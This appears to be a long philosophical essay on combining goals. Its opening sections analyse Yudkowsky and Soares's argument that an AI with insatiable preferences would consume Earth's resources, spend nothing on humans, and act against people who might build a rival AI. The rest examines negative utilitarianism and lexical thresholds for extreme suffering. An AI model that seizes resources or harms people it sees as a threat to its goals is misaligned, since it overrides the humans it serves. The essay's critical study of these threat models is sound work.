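The claim that the set is insatiable is correct for weighted sums, but not for every way of combining goals. In the worked example with a linear goal, every extra million adds 1 to the total, whatever happens to B. If the value of the whole were instead the lower of the two goals' values, it could never exceed B's maximum of 100, and more money would eventually be nearly useless. Forethought also considers multiplying factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. The product can still grow without limit if one factor does, but no one maximising it would let another factor fall to zero, because the product would then be zero.

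The step about complicated preferences depends on how the preferences are related. If an AI had 100 preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be over 99%. But if its developers had a method that limited all of its preferences at once, adding more preferences made by the same method would raise the chance much less.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe two ways an AI could want everything even if none of its goals had unlimited value. It might keep using resources because it was never certain of success, like the team sweeping for mines. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, and so keep building defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years later. Even an AI that cared only about painting one car red could use extra energy to make sure that the car was red and that nobody could ever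 paint it blue.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the supplement, describes the argument from adding preferences as a simplification of the deeper claim that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for a planning system than "push a little, but not too much". That may be true, but it would need its own evidence.

### From an insatiable whole to nothing for the rest

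The argument's conclusion is about the universe's *remaining* resources, those left after the satiable preferences have received their share. In the worked example, the foundation's goals taken together are insatiable, yet B still gets its $23 million. Similarly, the diver may want to keep improving the world without end, but she doesn't hold her breath to save air for that project. The other goals get nothing only if some further condition holds.

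Yudkowsky and Soares supply the missing premises with a comparison to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them. People destroy their habitat because they want land and wood, and too few care enough about chimpanzees to stop.

This comparison relies first on indifference. If someone clearing a forest doesn't care about chimpanzees, their survival isn't among his goals, so it can't compete as a satiable goal with an insatiable one. Similarly, the theatre gets its grant if the foundation's charter lists the arts, but if the charter doesn't mention them and the foundation owns the theatre building, the trustees will sell it and spend the money on morphine.

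A larger budget doesn't help a goal that has no weight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it captures by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to spend it on something he doesn't care about.

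In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that horses are still around after losing their economic use because some people like having them. He argues that an AI would likewise spare people if it enjoyed having them around more than whatever it could build from the same matter. This is the condition for avoiding a corner solution. An AI that cares about people a little will still spend nothing on them if the first unit spent on them adds less to the weighted sum than the best alternative.

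How much concern is enough for B to get something depends on the returns to A. Suppose B's value in the worked example has a weight of one-thousandth, so that its first unit adds only 0.01. If every unit spent on A adds 1, B gets nothing at any budget. If A's value is the square root of what it receives, its marginal value falls below 0.01 once the budget passes 2,500, and B gets something from then on. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention human values with a low weighting that take effect once other values are saturated. The square-root case shows that the other values don't have to be saturated, as long as their marginal value falls far enough. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have human values in this form at all. It might care slightly about some altered version of people, and spending on that would not help the people who exist.

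The red car goal looks less threatening if the AI also gives some weight to people's survival. Suppose a red car is worth 100 to the AI, and it has already reduced the chance of failure to one in a million. All the resources in the universe could then add at most 0.0001 to the expected value. If the AI valued people's survival at even 0.001, it would do better to leave them alone than to use them to reduce that chance further. So a goal that is endless only because certainty is unreachable crowds out everything else only if the AI is almost completely indifferent to everything else. A linear goal can do so without such indifference, because each additional unit is worth as much as the first.

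Human indifference would not have harmed chimpanzees if people had no use for forests. The second premise is therefore that the resources one goal needs are also useful for another. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that leaving humans alone "wouldn't be that expensive" for an AI, but add that it would still take some resources. To harm people this way, an agent would also need the power to take what they have, which a superintelligence would have but the foundation lacks.

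High stakes can lead an agent to abandon a goal it values if the options come as packages. Suppose a donor offers to raise the foundation's budget by a tenth on condition that it gives up the arts entirely, and that A is again linear at 1 a unit. With $100 million, the trustees should refuse, since accepting gives 110 and refusing gives 90 from the theatre plus 77 from A, or 167. With $1 billion, they should accept, since accepting gives 1,100 and refusing gives 90 + 977 = 1,067. The switch comes at about $670 million. A larger budget didn't hurt the theatre when the trustees could divide the money freely, but it does here because the gain to A grows with the budget while the loss of B stays the same.

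An AI could face such a package if people were able to threaten its plans, for example by building a rival AI. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. For a goal whose value is linear in resources, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is as bad as the certain loss of twenty galaxies. A small, satiable concern for people might not outweigh that risk.

These extra premises can be dangerous even without an insatiable goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with a few solar systems would still begin on Earth, and might use up the planet before it was satisfied. An appetite only has to exceed what is available, as with the satiable utility monster that could eat 200 loaves.

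### Preferences about more than resources

The argument also assumes that more resources can always help satisfy at least one of the AI's preferences. But a person may care about having kept her promises, and more money won't improve a promise she has already kept. A utility function can represent such a preference because it can assign value to a whole history of events, including the agent's own actions, as well as to the final state of the world.

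A share-trading program could copy a profit-maximising trader whenever the trader would act legally, and make no trade whenever the trader would break the law. It would score 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it. The program could be very profitable, but once it had followed the rule, extra money would not raise its score. Designers can also limit the options a program considers. A chess program that searches only legal moves can play far better than any human without looking for ways to win outside the game.

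So an agent can maximise a utility function consistently without wanting endless resources. But if one of its preferences is insatiable, that preference can still outweigh the others in a weighted sum. If the trading program valued profit without limit and counted each illegal trade as −50 in the same sum, it would break the law whenever doing so brought in more than 50. To prevent this, its designers would have to make legality a constraint that no profit can outweigh, or ensure that none of its preferences was insatiable.

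Yudkowsky thinks designers are unlikely to manage this. He argues that a utility function over the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If training produced a function with a hundred uncontrolled pieces, one of them would probably lack such a limit. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, he and Soares add that an AI satisfied with modest results would still have no reason to avoid building a harder-working AI to achieve them. But companies have reason to want agents with a narrow scope, since an agent that seized resources could do its owner a lot of damage. The disagreement is then about what kinds of agent people will build and whether the limits will last, and adding up utilities can't settle either question.

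### When a mixture of goals is unstable

For the foundation, three of the complaints about an unstable mixture depend on the returns. The table assumes that the trustees can divide the money freely and that the budget is above $23 million.

| Returns | One goal gets nothing | B's share shrinks as the budget grows | A small change of weights reverses the allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear at less than 10 a unit, B satiable | No, if the budget exceeds what B receives | Yes | No |
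| A linear at 10 or more a unit, B satiable | Yes, B | No, it stays at zero | No |
| Both linear | Yes, unless they tie | No | Yes, if the marginal values are close |
| Both logarithmic | No | No | No |
| A worth its square root, B satiable | No | Yes | No |

Even when B loses all its funding to a linear A, it loses it gradually. B's grant falls from about $1 million to nothing as A's value per unit rises from 9 to 10. The whole budget jumps from one goal to the other only when both goals are linear.

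A weighted sum has no later priorities, so the remaining complaint, that later priorities never apply, cannot arise under any of these returns. The sum compares the theatre's first million with the millions for pain relief from the start, even when the theatre's million ranks lower.

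## Why extreme suffering might take lexical priority

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain for schools and the arts would justify leaving a dying patient without morphine. Some philosophers think no gain could be large enough. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, especially when they belong to different people. He also criticised utilitarians for assuming "a continuous pleasure-pain scale", on which pain is negative pleasure. In 1958 R. N. Smart named the principle of minimising suffering "negative utilitarianism", and objected that it would favour destroying the world.

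### Ord's four forms of negative utilitarianism

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguished four forms of the view in order to argue against all of them. Each form holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, but they rank outcomes differently:

- Absolute: only suffering counts. Other authors call this strict or strong negative utilitarianism.
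- Lexical: suffering and happiness both count, but no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: happiness can make up for minor suffering, but some suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh.
- Weak: enough happiness can make up for any suffering, but suffering counts more, at some exchange rate or according to some more complicated formula.

A trustee who held the absolute view would regret the theatre's closure only if it made someone suffer. On the lexical view, she would consider the theatre only to break ties between plans that prevented equal suffering. On the threshold view, she could weigh the theatre against sore knees but never against terminal agony. On the weak view, she would compare everything, with a heavy weight on suffering.

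Ord objects to the absolute form by imagining a utopia without suffering. Something threatens to reduce its people to lives whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. Those lives would contain no suffering either, so the absolute view gives no reason to prevent the change. The lexical form does, because it counts happiness when suffering is equal. But it would also require reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to spare one person the prick of a rose's thorn, even if she would be reduced too and the pleasure of smelling the rose already made up for the prick.

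These examples give people with negative utilitarian sympathies a good reason to adopt a threshold. Someone can think that a pinprick is trivial but that nothing makes up for years of torture. Ord objects that a threshold requires an implausible jump somewhere between the two. Knutsson (2016) replies that the boundary could be vague, like the boundary between having hair and being bald.

Ord also thinks the weak form may be incoherent. Suffering and happiness have no natural common unit, so it is unclear what it means for suffering to matter more. Knutsson answers that this problem, if it is one, affects ordinary utilitarianism just as much. Ordinary utilitarians also need to say how much pleasure equals a given pain, but they don't need to further distinguish what is good for a person from what is good morally.

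Ord's main objection applies to all four forms. Suppose everyone could gain 10 units of happiness by accepting 5 units of suffering, with both measured by their effect on the person's own well-being. If happiness matters morally only a tenth as much as suffering, the gain counts as 1 and the loss as 5, so the weak form would forbid a trade that benefits everyone. The threshold form would forbid such trades whenever the suffering was above the threshold.

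Ord says people make similar trades all the time when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to get to the theatre. Knutsson replies that a healthy person sprinting for a bus may not be suffering at all, and that exercise prevents worse suffering later. This is a fair answer to the examples, but it doesn't address the trade of 5 for 10. The threshold form depends on whether enough happiness could ever make extreme suffering worth accepting. A woman who knowingly goes through an agonising labour because she wants a child may be making this trade.

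Ord opened his essay by saying that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson named several who had endorsed it or a similar view, including Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and Thomas Metzinger. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* lists Edmund Gurney, Joseph Mendola and Richard Ryder as defenders of views similar to the threshold form. So the view has had more support than Ord thought, though this is only weak evidence that it is true.

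### Adding up welfare without an exchange rate

A utilitarian might think that lexical thresholds are ruled out from the start, because adding up welfare seems to imply that enough happiness can offset any suffering. But this does not follow from the standard premises. Total utilitarianism usually combines five claims:

1. The consequences of an act determine whether it is right.
2. Only welfare matters for its own sake.
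3. Everyone's welfare matters equally.
4. The value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it.
5. People should bring about the best outcome they can.

None of these claims implies that a single number can measure welfare. Suppose the trustees describe each outcome by a pair (*e*, *w*), where *e* is the number of hours of extreme suffering and *w* is the net value of all other welfare. They add the two parts separately, so (1, 30) and (2, −10) make (3, 20). They rank the pairs lexically, by lowest *e* and then by highest *w*. The trustees can accept all five claims and still rank (0, 0) above (1, *w*), however large *w* is.

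A utilitarian needs a further premise to show that happiness can always offset suffering. The premise is that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any other amount, however large. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean property. Ordinary numbers have it. For example, a million copies of a thousandth add up to 1,000. The trustees' pairs lack it because no number of ordinary goods is worth as much as avoiding one hour of extreme suffering.

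A utilitarian can therefore either deny that happiness can offset all suffering or accept the Archimedean property without contradicting herself, so the mathematics cannot settle which view of suffering is correct.

The trustees' ranking is complete, meaning that of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. But the ranking violates continuity, which requires that if every outcome in a sequence is at least as good as a given alternative, the outcome they approach is also at least as good as that alternative. The outcomes (1/2, 0), (2/3, 0), (3/4, 0) and so on are all better than (1, 5), since each contains less than an hour of extreme suffering. But they approach (1, 0), which is worse than (1, 5).

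In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no function that assigns a real number to each pair of real numbers can reproduce a lexical ranking. This result is stronger than the failure of fixed weights because it covers every possible formula. For any amount of extreme suffering *e*, the outcome (*e*, 1) is better than (*e*, 0), so there must be a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of *e* cannot overlap, because every outcome with less extreme suffering scores higher than every outcome with more. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each value of *e* would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such scores can exist.

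If *e* can only be a whole number, such as the number of people in agony, a single score is possible. When *w* is zero or more, the trustees could use

*u* = −*e* + *w*/(1 + *w*).

The last term never reaches 1, so it can never make up for one more person in agony. However, these scores do not add up as welfare should. With nobody in agony, *w* = 1 gives a score of 0.5, but doubling *w* gives 0.67 instead of 1. The trustees would still need to add the pairs before calculating the score, so they might as well rank the pairs directly.

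Some utilitarians argue against lexical priority by appealing to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if they were maximising the expected value of a real-valued function. But believers in lexical priority reject one of those conditions, a form of continuity, so the theorem alone cannot show that they are wrong.

Suffering can also be impossible to outweigh even if all value is measured in ordinary numbers. Knutsson imagines that the value of happiness has a ceiling of 1 million units. Happiness could then outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 500,000, but not suffering with a disvalue of 2 million. This is the combination of limited goodness and unlimited badness that Parfit found hard to accept. The ceiling does not give extreme suffering a special status, because 2 million tiny pains with a disvalue of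 one unit each would be just as impossible to outweigh.

*Against Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this ceiling on the value of happiness ad hoc. If torture is only as bad as a large number of headaches, it seems strange that no amount of happiness beyond the first million units could make up for one more headache. A ceiling on the value of each person's happiness would also imply that two people with 1,000,000 units each are better off in total than one person with 999,999 and another with a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros).

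### Testing the intuition

The case for a lexical threshold depends on whether some suffering is too bad for happiness to offset. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the belief that some suffering is this bad among the main intuitions behind suffering-focused ethics. Many people who share it think of Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), in which the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave and never return.

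In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) doubts that sympathy for those who leave has much to do with lexical priority. Leaving does not help the child, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to bring about a better outcome. He thinks readers sympathise because the city wrongs the child by using her for its own benefit. When he imagines instead that she lives in a far-off country, and that Omelas is happy independently of her suffering but would have to give up its happiness to save her, he no longer has the same reaction. Jamie Mayerfeld, who discusses an earlier version of the case by William James, says his own intuition survives when nobody uses the suffering as a means.

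The foundation's position is closer to Mogensen's revised case than to Le Guin's original. The theatre does not cause any patient's pain, and its audience does not benefit from that pain. Someone who would leave Omelas could therefore still vote for the theatre's grant.

Ord suggests another explanation for the intuition. A person in agony is usually much worse off than a person who could be a little happier, so a preference for helping her might reflect a preference for helping whoever is worse off. To separate these explanations, he compares sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering with giving some happiness to a person with a wretched life. People who would rather help the wretched person prioritize the worse off, at least in part. But this test uses minor suffering, so it cannot rule out a separate priority for agony.

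A different thought experiment leaves out wrongdoing and inequality between people. Imagine a perfectly rational woman who cares only about her own pleasure and suffering and knows exactly what every experience would feel like. She will live through everyone's life, one after another, so what is best for her is also best according to a utilitarian who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter. Someone offers her seventy years of the worst possible torture, followed by as much happiness as she likes. If she would refuse no matter how much happiness came afterwards, then some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to offset.

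Nobody can be confident whether she would refuse. People who think she would can point out that most philosophers are comfortable when they think about extreme suffering, and that people remember pain poorly. During attacks of cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known, some patients think about suicide. But severe pain can also distort judgement. A patient who says during an attack that nothing could make it worthwhile can judge the pain well but is poorly placed to judge a thousand happy years. The imaginary chooser knows both equally well, so she might choose differently from the patient.

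The length of the torture may also affect people's answers. Many who would refuse seventy years of it might accept seventy minutes. If intensity alone determines whether suffering is above the threshold, length should not matter.

People who are sure she would refuse have found an unwelcome implication of total utilitarianism, but to support the lexical view they would also need to show that its own implications are easier to accept. Suppose the same woman must choose between two futures. In one, she endures seventy years of torture and then lives a trillion happy lives. In the other, the torture ends an hour earlier, but the trillion lives that follow are all full of suffering just below the threshold. On the simplest lexical view, she must choose the second because it contains an hour less of the worst suffering. This seems at least as hard to believe as the claim that enough happiness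 could make up for torture.

A defender of the lexical view could reply that it is misleading to describe any suffering as "just below" the threshold, because crossing it changes the character of suffering so much, but they would then need to explain what changes.

The thought experiment also treats suffering and happiness in different people's lives as if they belonged to one person. Someone who would accept torture for her own later happiness might still agree with Popper that nobody should torture one person to make another happy. Many people would draw this distinction, though a total utilitarian cannot.

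### A lexical threshold from general principles

Mogensen reaches the same conclusion less directly, by deriving a lexical threshold from principles about populations that many people already find plausible. He does not claim that anyone should accept the conclusion, and is just as interested in what they would have to believe to reject it.

Mogensen's version of the view concerns whole lives. It holds that some lives are so terrible that adding even one to a population makes the outcome worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are. This is narrower than the priority the foundation's trustees have in mind. It would cover a child who experienced nothing but torture. It would not give lexical priority to morphine for most dying patients, because a patient who has eighty good years followed by a month of agony has still had a life well worth living.

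He uses five premises:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if one population is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Separability: adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes which is better.
- Torture is worse: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
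- Good lives can always be outweighed: however many good lives someone adds, and however good they are, adding enough lives that are not worth living will make the overall result worse.

The premise about torture denies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Tim Mulgan illustrated that conclusion with ten billion people who live long lives of "unalloyed excruciating agony". According to the conclusion, their existence would be less bad than that of a vast number of people whose lives fall slightly short of being worth living.

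Mogensen first shows that if a large group of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then so is a single tortured life. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as 1,000 slightly bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2,000 slightly bad lives, and ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion slightly bad ones. This contradicts the assumption that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

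Suppose someone adds some number of wonderful lives to the world. By the last premise, also adding enough slightly bad lives, perhaps a quadrillion, would make the whole addition bad. But one tortured life is worse than a quadrillion slightly bad ones, so adding the wonderful lives together with one tortured life must also make the world worse. The same reasoning works for any number of wonderful lives, which gives the lexical threshold.

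Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting at least one premise. Mogensen says he cannot take rejecting transitivity seriously. Without separability, the value of adding people could depend on others whom nobody can affect, and Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children." This problem arises for theories that rank populations by average welfare and for those on which extra good lives count for less when there are already many.

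Rejecting completeness is more plausible, because some populations may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. But the proof needs completeness only for the step from many tortured lives to one. Without it, Mogensen can still show that there is some number of tortured lives that no number of good lives can compensate for. That number might be very large, such as Mulgan's ten billion. However, Mogensen cites an estimate that 10²⁸ people could live in the future. If that many do, one tortured life in every billion billion would add up to ten billion.

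People could reject the premise about torture by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarians already accept it, and the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they cannot see why it is repugnant. Someone could instead hold that tortured lives are neither always worse than slightly bad ones nor ever better, but they would then have to give up completeness as well. If ten billion tortured lives were at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, they would be better than that number plus one, which is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion again. Giving up both premises still leaves a disturbing result, because adding enough tortured lives could prevent any number of blissful lives from making the outcome at least as good as before.

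The premise that no number of slightly bad lives can be as bad as enough torture already ranks bad lives lexically. Mogensen's argument extends that ranking to good lives. This makes it a strong challenge to someone who finds the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion absurd but thinks happiness can make up for any suffering. A total utilitarian who rejects all lexical rankings does not face this challenge.

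Someone could reject the premise that enough bad lives always outweigh good ones. Under Lexical Total Utilitarianism, each life gets a pair of numbers. The first covers what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second covers more trivial goods and bads. Suppose a flourishing life is (1, 0), a slightly bad life is (0, −1) and a tortured life is (−50, 0). One flourishing life can then make up for any number of slightly bad lives, because a higher total on the first number wins whatever the total on the second. But 51 flourishing lives can also make up for a tortured one. So ranking by pairs gives suffering lexical priority only if no good can offset a negative first number.

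The drawback of this option is that the existence of people with wonderful lives could justify any number of lives that are not worth living, provided those lives were only slightly bad. This matters for judging the present world, because most sentient beings are animals, and many may have lives of that kind. Mogensen discusses chickens raised for meat, of which American farms produced nearly 9 billion in 2007. One study found that about 28% of such birds had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. If the chickens' lives are slightly bad and enough of them can outweigh any good life, the world as a whole may be bad. An optimist could avoid that conclusion by holding that the best human lives can outweigh any number of slightly bad ones.

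### Urgency and the wish to thrive

Jonathan Leighton, of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), bases the priority on urgency instead. In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, he argues that suffering has an inherent need for relief, but that a contented person has no comparable need for bliss, and that there is no urgency to create happy people in the future. He concludes that happiness cannot simply balance out suffering, and that combining them into a single total hides how urgently some people need help.

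Urgency seems to be a better reason to act on suffering first than to think that happiness can never outweigh it. Ord points out that many people believe they have a duty to prevent suffering but no duty to make others happier, even though they think happiness is good and can outweigh suffering. The trustees could likewise feel no pressure to build a theatre and still believe that the world would be better with one.

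Leighton also denies that many small pains can add up to one case of agony. He describes extreme suffering as so unbearable that a person would, at that moment, prefer to end their life. A walker can climb many small hills without getting the altitude sickness that one Himalayan trek might cause. Similarly, he says, distress signals produce agony only when they occur together in one brain.

The comparison shows that many mild pains differ from agony, but not that they cannot be worse overall. A thousand sprained ankles will never add up to a broken leg, but a doctor who could prevent only one or the other might reasonably choose to prevent the sprains. Leighton also needs to claim that no number of lesser harms can be as bad as extreme suffering, which is the point in dispute.

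He does add up cases of similar intensity, so relieving several people in agony is better than relieving one. His proposed statistics follow the same principle, recording the days people spend with suffering of at least 9 out of 10 separately from the years they spend at 7 or above. Like the trustees' pairs, these separate figures prevent a large improvement in milder suffering from hiding an increase in the worst.

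Leighton calls his framework "xNU+". OPIS explains that the "U" stands for utilitarianism, but only in the sense of trying to have the greatest impact. The "N" stands for "negative", meaning the focus on suffering, and the "x" for the priority of extreme suffering over minor pains. The "+" is there because people want happy and meaningful lives, and an ethical framework has to leave room for this if anyone is to follow it.

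The "+" makes Leighton's view much less demanding than a lexical ranking applied directly to a budget. He accepts that any workable decision-making must respect people's desire to thrive and their strong intuitions against causing harm, even if this results in more extreme suffering. The trustees could therefore keep funding the theatre while some patients still lacked morphine. But Leighton does not put happiness on the same ethical level as suffering. The theatre would get its grant because people are unwilling to live without such things. If they became more willing to make sacrifices, the grant could shrink even though the plays were just as good.

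## Where the severity threshold lies

Trustees who give extreme suffering lexical priority still have to decide which applications qualify. Leighton's proposed statistics use 9 out of 10 on a pain scale as a cutoff, but the number alone is not a reason to begin priority there rather than at 8. Defenders of lexical thresholds have tried to explain where priority begins by appealing to the intensity of pain, whether the sufferer can consent to it, and the different feelings that make up an experience.

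### Intensity, consent and components

In *How to accept the transitivity of better than*, Klocksiem (2016) places the threshold at a certain intensity, above which experiences are lexically greater, for good or ill, than those below it. According to *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022), Klocksiem draws the line for pain between "discomfort" and "genuine pain". This line is low, since a bad toothache is presumably genuine pain. Klocksiem does not claim that every episode above the line outranks everything below it, because some episodes would be too brief for anyone to notice.

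*Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) discusses the consent criterion, which gives priority to suffering so intense that the sufferer is unable to consent to it. Vinding calls such suffering unbearable. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) also describes a threshold based on components of experience, such as an intensely painful headache or intense despair. On this view, enough mild pain could be worse than any one of these components, but no amount could be worse than several of them at once.

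A man with a broken leg is in a remote clinic that has run out of painkillers. His pain stays at 7 out of 10 all night. For the first two hours he jokes with the nurse. By the tenth hour he has not slept, and he begs her to do anything to make it stop.

If the threshold is an intensity of 8, he never qualifies for priority. If it is 6, he qualifies from the start, while still joking. Under the consent criterion, he qualifies around the tenth hour, although the pain itself has not changed. Under the components criterion, he qualifies only if the pain comes with something else, such as panic or despair.

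The trustees would fund different things under each criterion. Suppose a volunteer could sit with the man and keep him calm enough to bear the pain until morning. Paying for volunteers would then prevent extreme suffering under the consent criterion, but not under the intensity criterion, because his pain would still be 7 out of 10.

Consent better explains why the threshold matters, but it is harder to apply. A newborn baby or a pig cannot consent to anything, so the trustees would have to guess whether it would accept the pain if it could. People also change their minds. A woman may agree to give birth without pain relief, beg for the pain to stop halfway through, and be glad afterwards that she went ahead. If her judgement during labour counts, much ordinary medical pain is above the threshold. If her earlier judgement counts, the same agony could be below the threshold for her and above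 it for someone else.

### The sequence argument

Whichever criterion the trustees adopt, they face an objection that philosophers call a sequence, spectrum or continuum argument. Suppose pains range in severity from 100 (the worst torture) to 1 (a mild ache), and each lasts a day.

1. One person suffers at 100.
2. It would be worse if ten people suffered at 99, since their pain is almost as bad and there are ten times as many of them.
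3. It would be worse still if a hundred people suffered at 98.
4. After 99 such steps, 10⁹⁹ people have a mild ache.
5. Each outcome is worse than the one before, so the last is worse than the first. Enough mild aches are therefore worse than torture.

The argument has three premises:

- Small steps: a finite series of pains connects torture to a mild ache, and each is only slightly milder than the one before.
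- Trade-offs between neighbours: however many people have one of these pains, it would be worse if enough people had the next milder one instead.
- Transitivity: the small comparisons link up into a single one between the mild aches and the torture.

Some versions support the premise about neighbours by assuming completeness. If no amount of one pain is worse than every amount of its milder neighbour, completeness implies that for any amount of the first pain, some amount of the milder one is at least as bad.

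The argument compares pains with other pains. Knutsson distinguishes the claim that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort from the claim that no good can counterbalance torture. A trustee who thinks that happiness can offset any number of headaches but never torture cannot escape the argument by accepting only the second claim, unless she gives up transitivity or separability. If a billion headaches were at least as bad as a day of torture, enough happiness to make up for the headaches would also make up for the torture. So she must hold that no number of headaches is as bad as torture.

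Some versions of the argument are easier to answer because they describe causes of pain instead of pain itself. One that Vinding discusses starts with burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day, then 490 degrees for 10 days, 480 degrees for 100 days and so on, down to 50 degrees for 10⁴⁵ days. A moment of uncomfortable heat is mild, but 10⁴⁵ days of it would almost certainly become unbearable. Someone can therefore agree that the last stage is worse than the first without agreeing that mild discomfort can outweigh agony. The version with separate people avoids this problem because nobody's ache lasts longer than a day.

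Like Leighton, Vinding doubts that the badness of pains adds up like ordinary numbers, since a pain rated 100 is not made up of 100 pains rated 1. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, finds that intuitions conflict about whether all pains fit on a single scale. These doubts weaken the direct argument that enough small pains must add up to a large one, but they don't rebut the sequence argument, in which the ratings are only labels and each comparison is between very similar pains.

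### Accepting a sharp break

The simplest reply is that the premise about neighbours is false at some point in the sequence. If the threshold is 80, a day of pain at 80 is worse than any number of days at 79, so the sequence stops there. Klocksiem's model works this way and preserves transitivity.

The drawback is that the trustees would have to relieve one person at 80 before a billion people at 79, although a patient might not be able to tell the two pains apart. Some defenders reply that pain doesn't vary smoothly, and that the nervous system has a few distinct states, the worst of which is a kind of collapse. If that were true, the sequence would contain a large step. But this claim about the brain would need evidence, and it would have to be true of how pain feels as well as of how the nerves behave.

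Vinding tries to show that a lexical view does not need such a break, using a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose that three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. The sequence "one stubbed toe, one second of torture, two seconds, three seconds" then leads from a stubbed toe to something lexically worse. Yet each item after the first is no worse than enough copies of the item before it. Three seconds of torture, for example, are no worse than enough separate episodes of two seconds.

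This works only if seconds of torture suffered by different people can combine to pass the threshold. If one person must suffer all three seconds, the sharp break moves from the intensity of the pain to its length. Enough stubbed toes would be as bad as two seconds of torture for one person, and therefore enough would be as bad as two seconds for each of a million people. But three seconds for one person would be worse than any number of stubbed toes, and therefore worse than two seconds for each of a million people.

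If seconds of torture combine across different people, the view conflicts with separability, because a third second would have lexical importance only if two others had occurred, perhaps on another continent.

### A break in kind

Vinding argues in a later essay that a break can be abrupt in one way and gradual in another. People who think that only pleasure and pain matter already accept one such break. They hold that no number of neutral experiences is as bad as one very slightly unpleasant experience, even though that experience is hardly bad at all. Vinding suggests that a similar break might occur further up the scale. If discomfort came from one brain circuit and genuine pain from another, a pain that barely activated the second circuit would have a little of a new kind of badness that no discomfort has. There could be several such breaks, including another between genuine pain and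 unbearable suffering.

The comparison shows that lexical rankings are more familiar than they sound. But neutral experiences cannot outweigh anything because they are not bad, whereas pain just below the threshold may be terrible. If a trace of the new kind of badness, however small, outranks any amount of the old kind, the trustees must still leave a billion people at 79 to spare one person at 80. Klocksiem also says that his threshold depends only on a numerical relationship between the magnitudes and values of experiences, not on a fundamental difference in kind.

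### Letting repeated pains count for less

Another way to resist the sequence is to give each further instance of the same pain less weight, so that the total approaches a limit. Suppose the first pain counts at its full severity, and each further pain of the same severity counts 2% less than the one before. Any number of pains at severity 1 then adds up to less than 50, so a single torture at severity 100 is worse than all of them together.

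This spreads the break along the whole sequence. Pains at 99 can never total more than 4,950, and the pains of 228 people at 100 exceed that, so their suffering is worse than that of any number of people at 99. The same holds between every other pair of neighbouring levels. That is easier to accept than one person outranking a billion, but it still ranks 228 people above any number of people who suffer almost as badly.

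The method also makes the badness of someone's pain depend on how many others share it, which Parfit found so hard to believe about his two hells. Vinding suggests that each further pain might count in full when the trustees compare it with pains of the same intensity, and for less only when they compare it with worse ones. This gives the right answer for the hells if every prisoner's agony is equally intense. But the trustees usually have to compare pains of different intensities, and then the 228th patient's pain would still count for much less than the first patient's.

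### Nebel's lexical view

In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) defends a lexical view that gives up completeness but keeps transitivity and separability. He mainly asks how ranking outcomes by total well-being could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but he also applies the view to pain. Suppose that a prisoner faces many years of torture, and someone can either shorten it or relieve minor headaches for a very large number of people. Nebel thinks it would be wrong to relieve the headaches rather than spare the prisoner a year of torture. If the prisoner would be spared only a few hours, he thinks either choice might be permissible.

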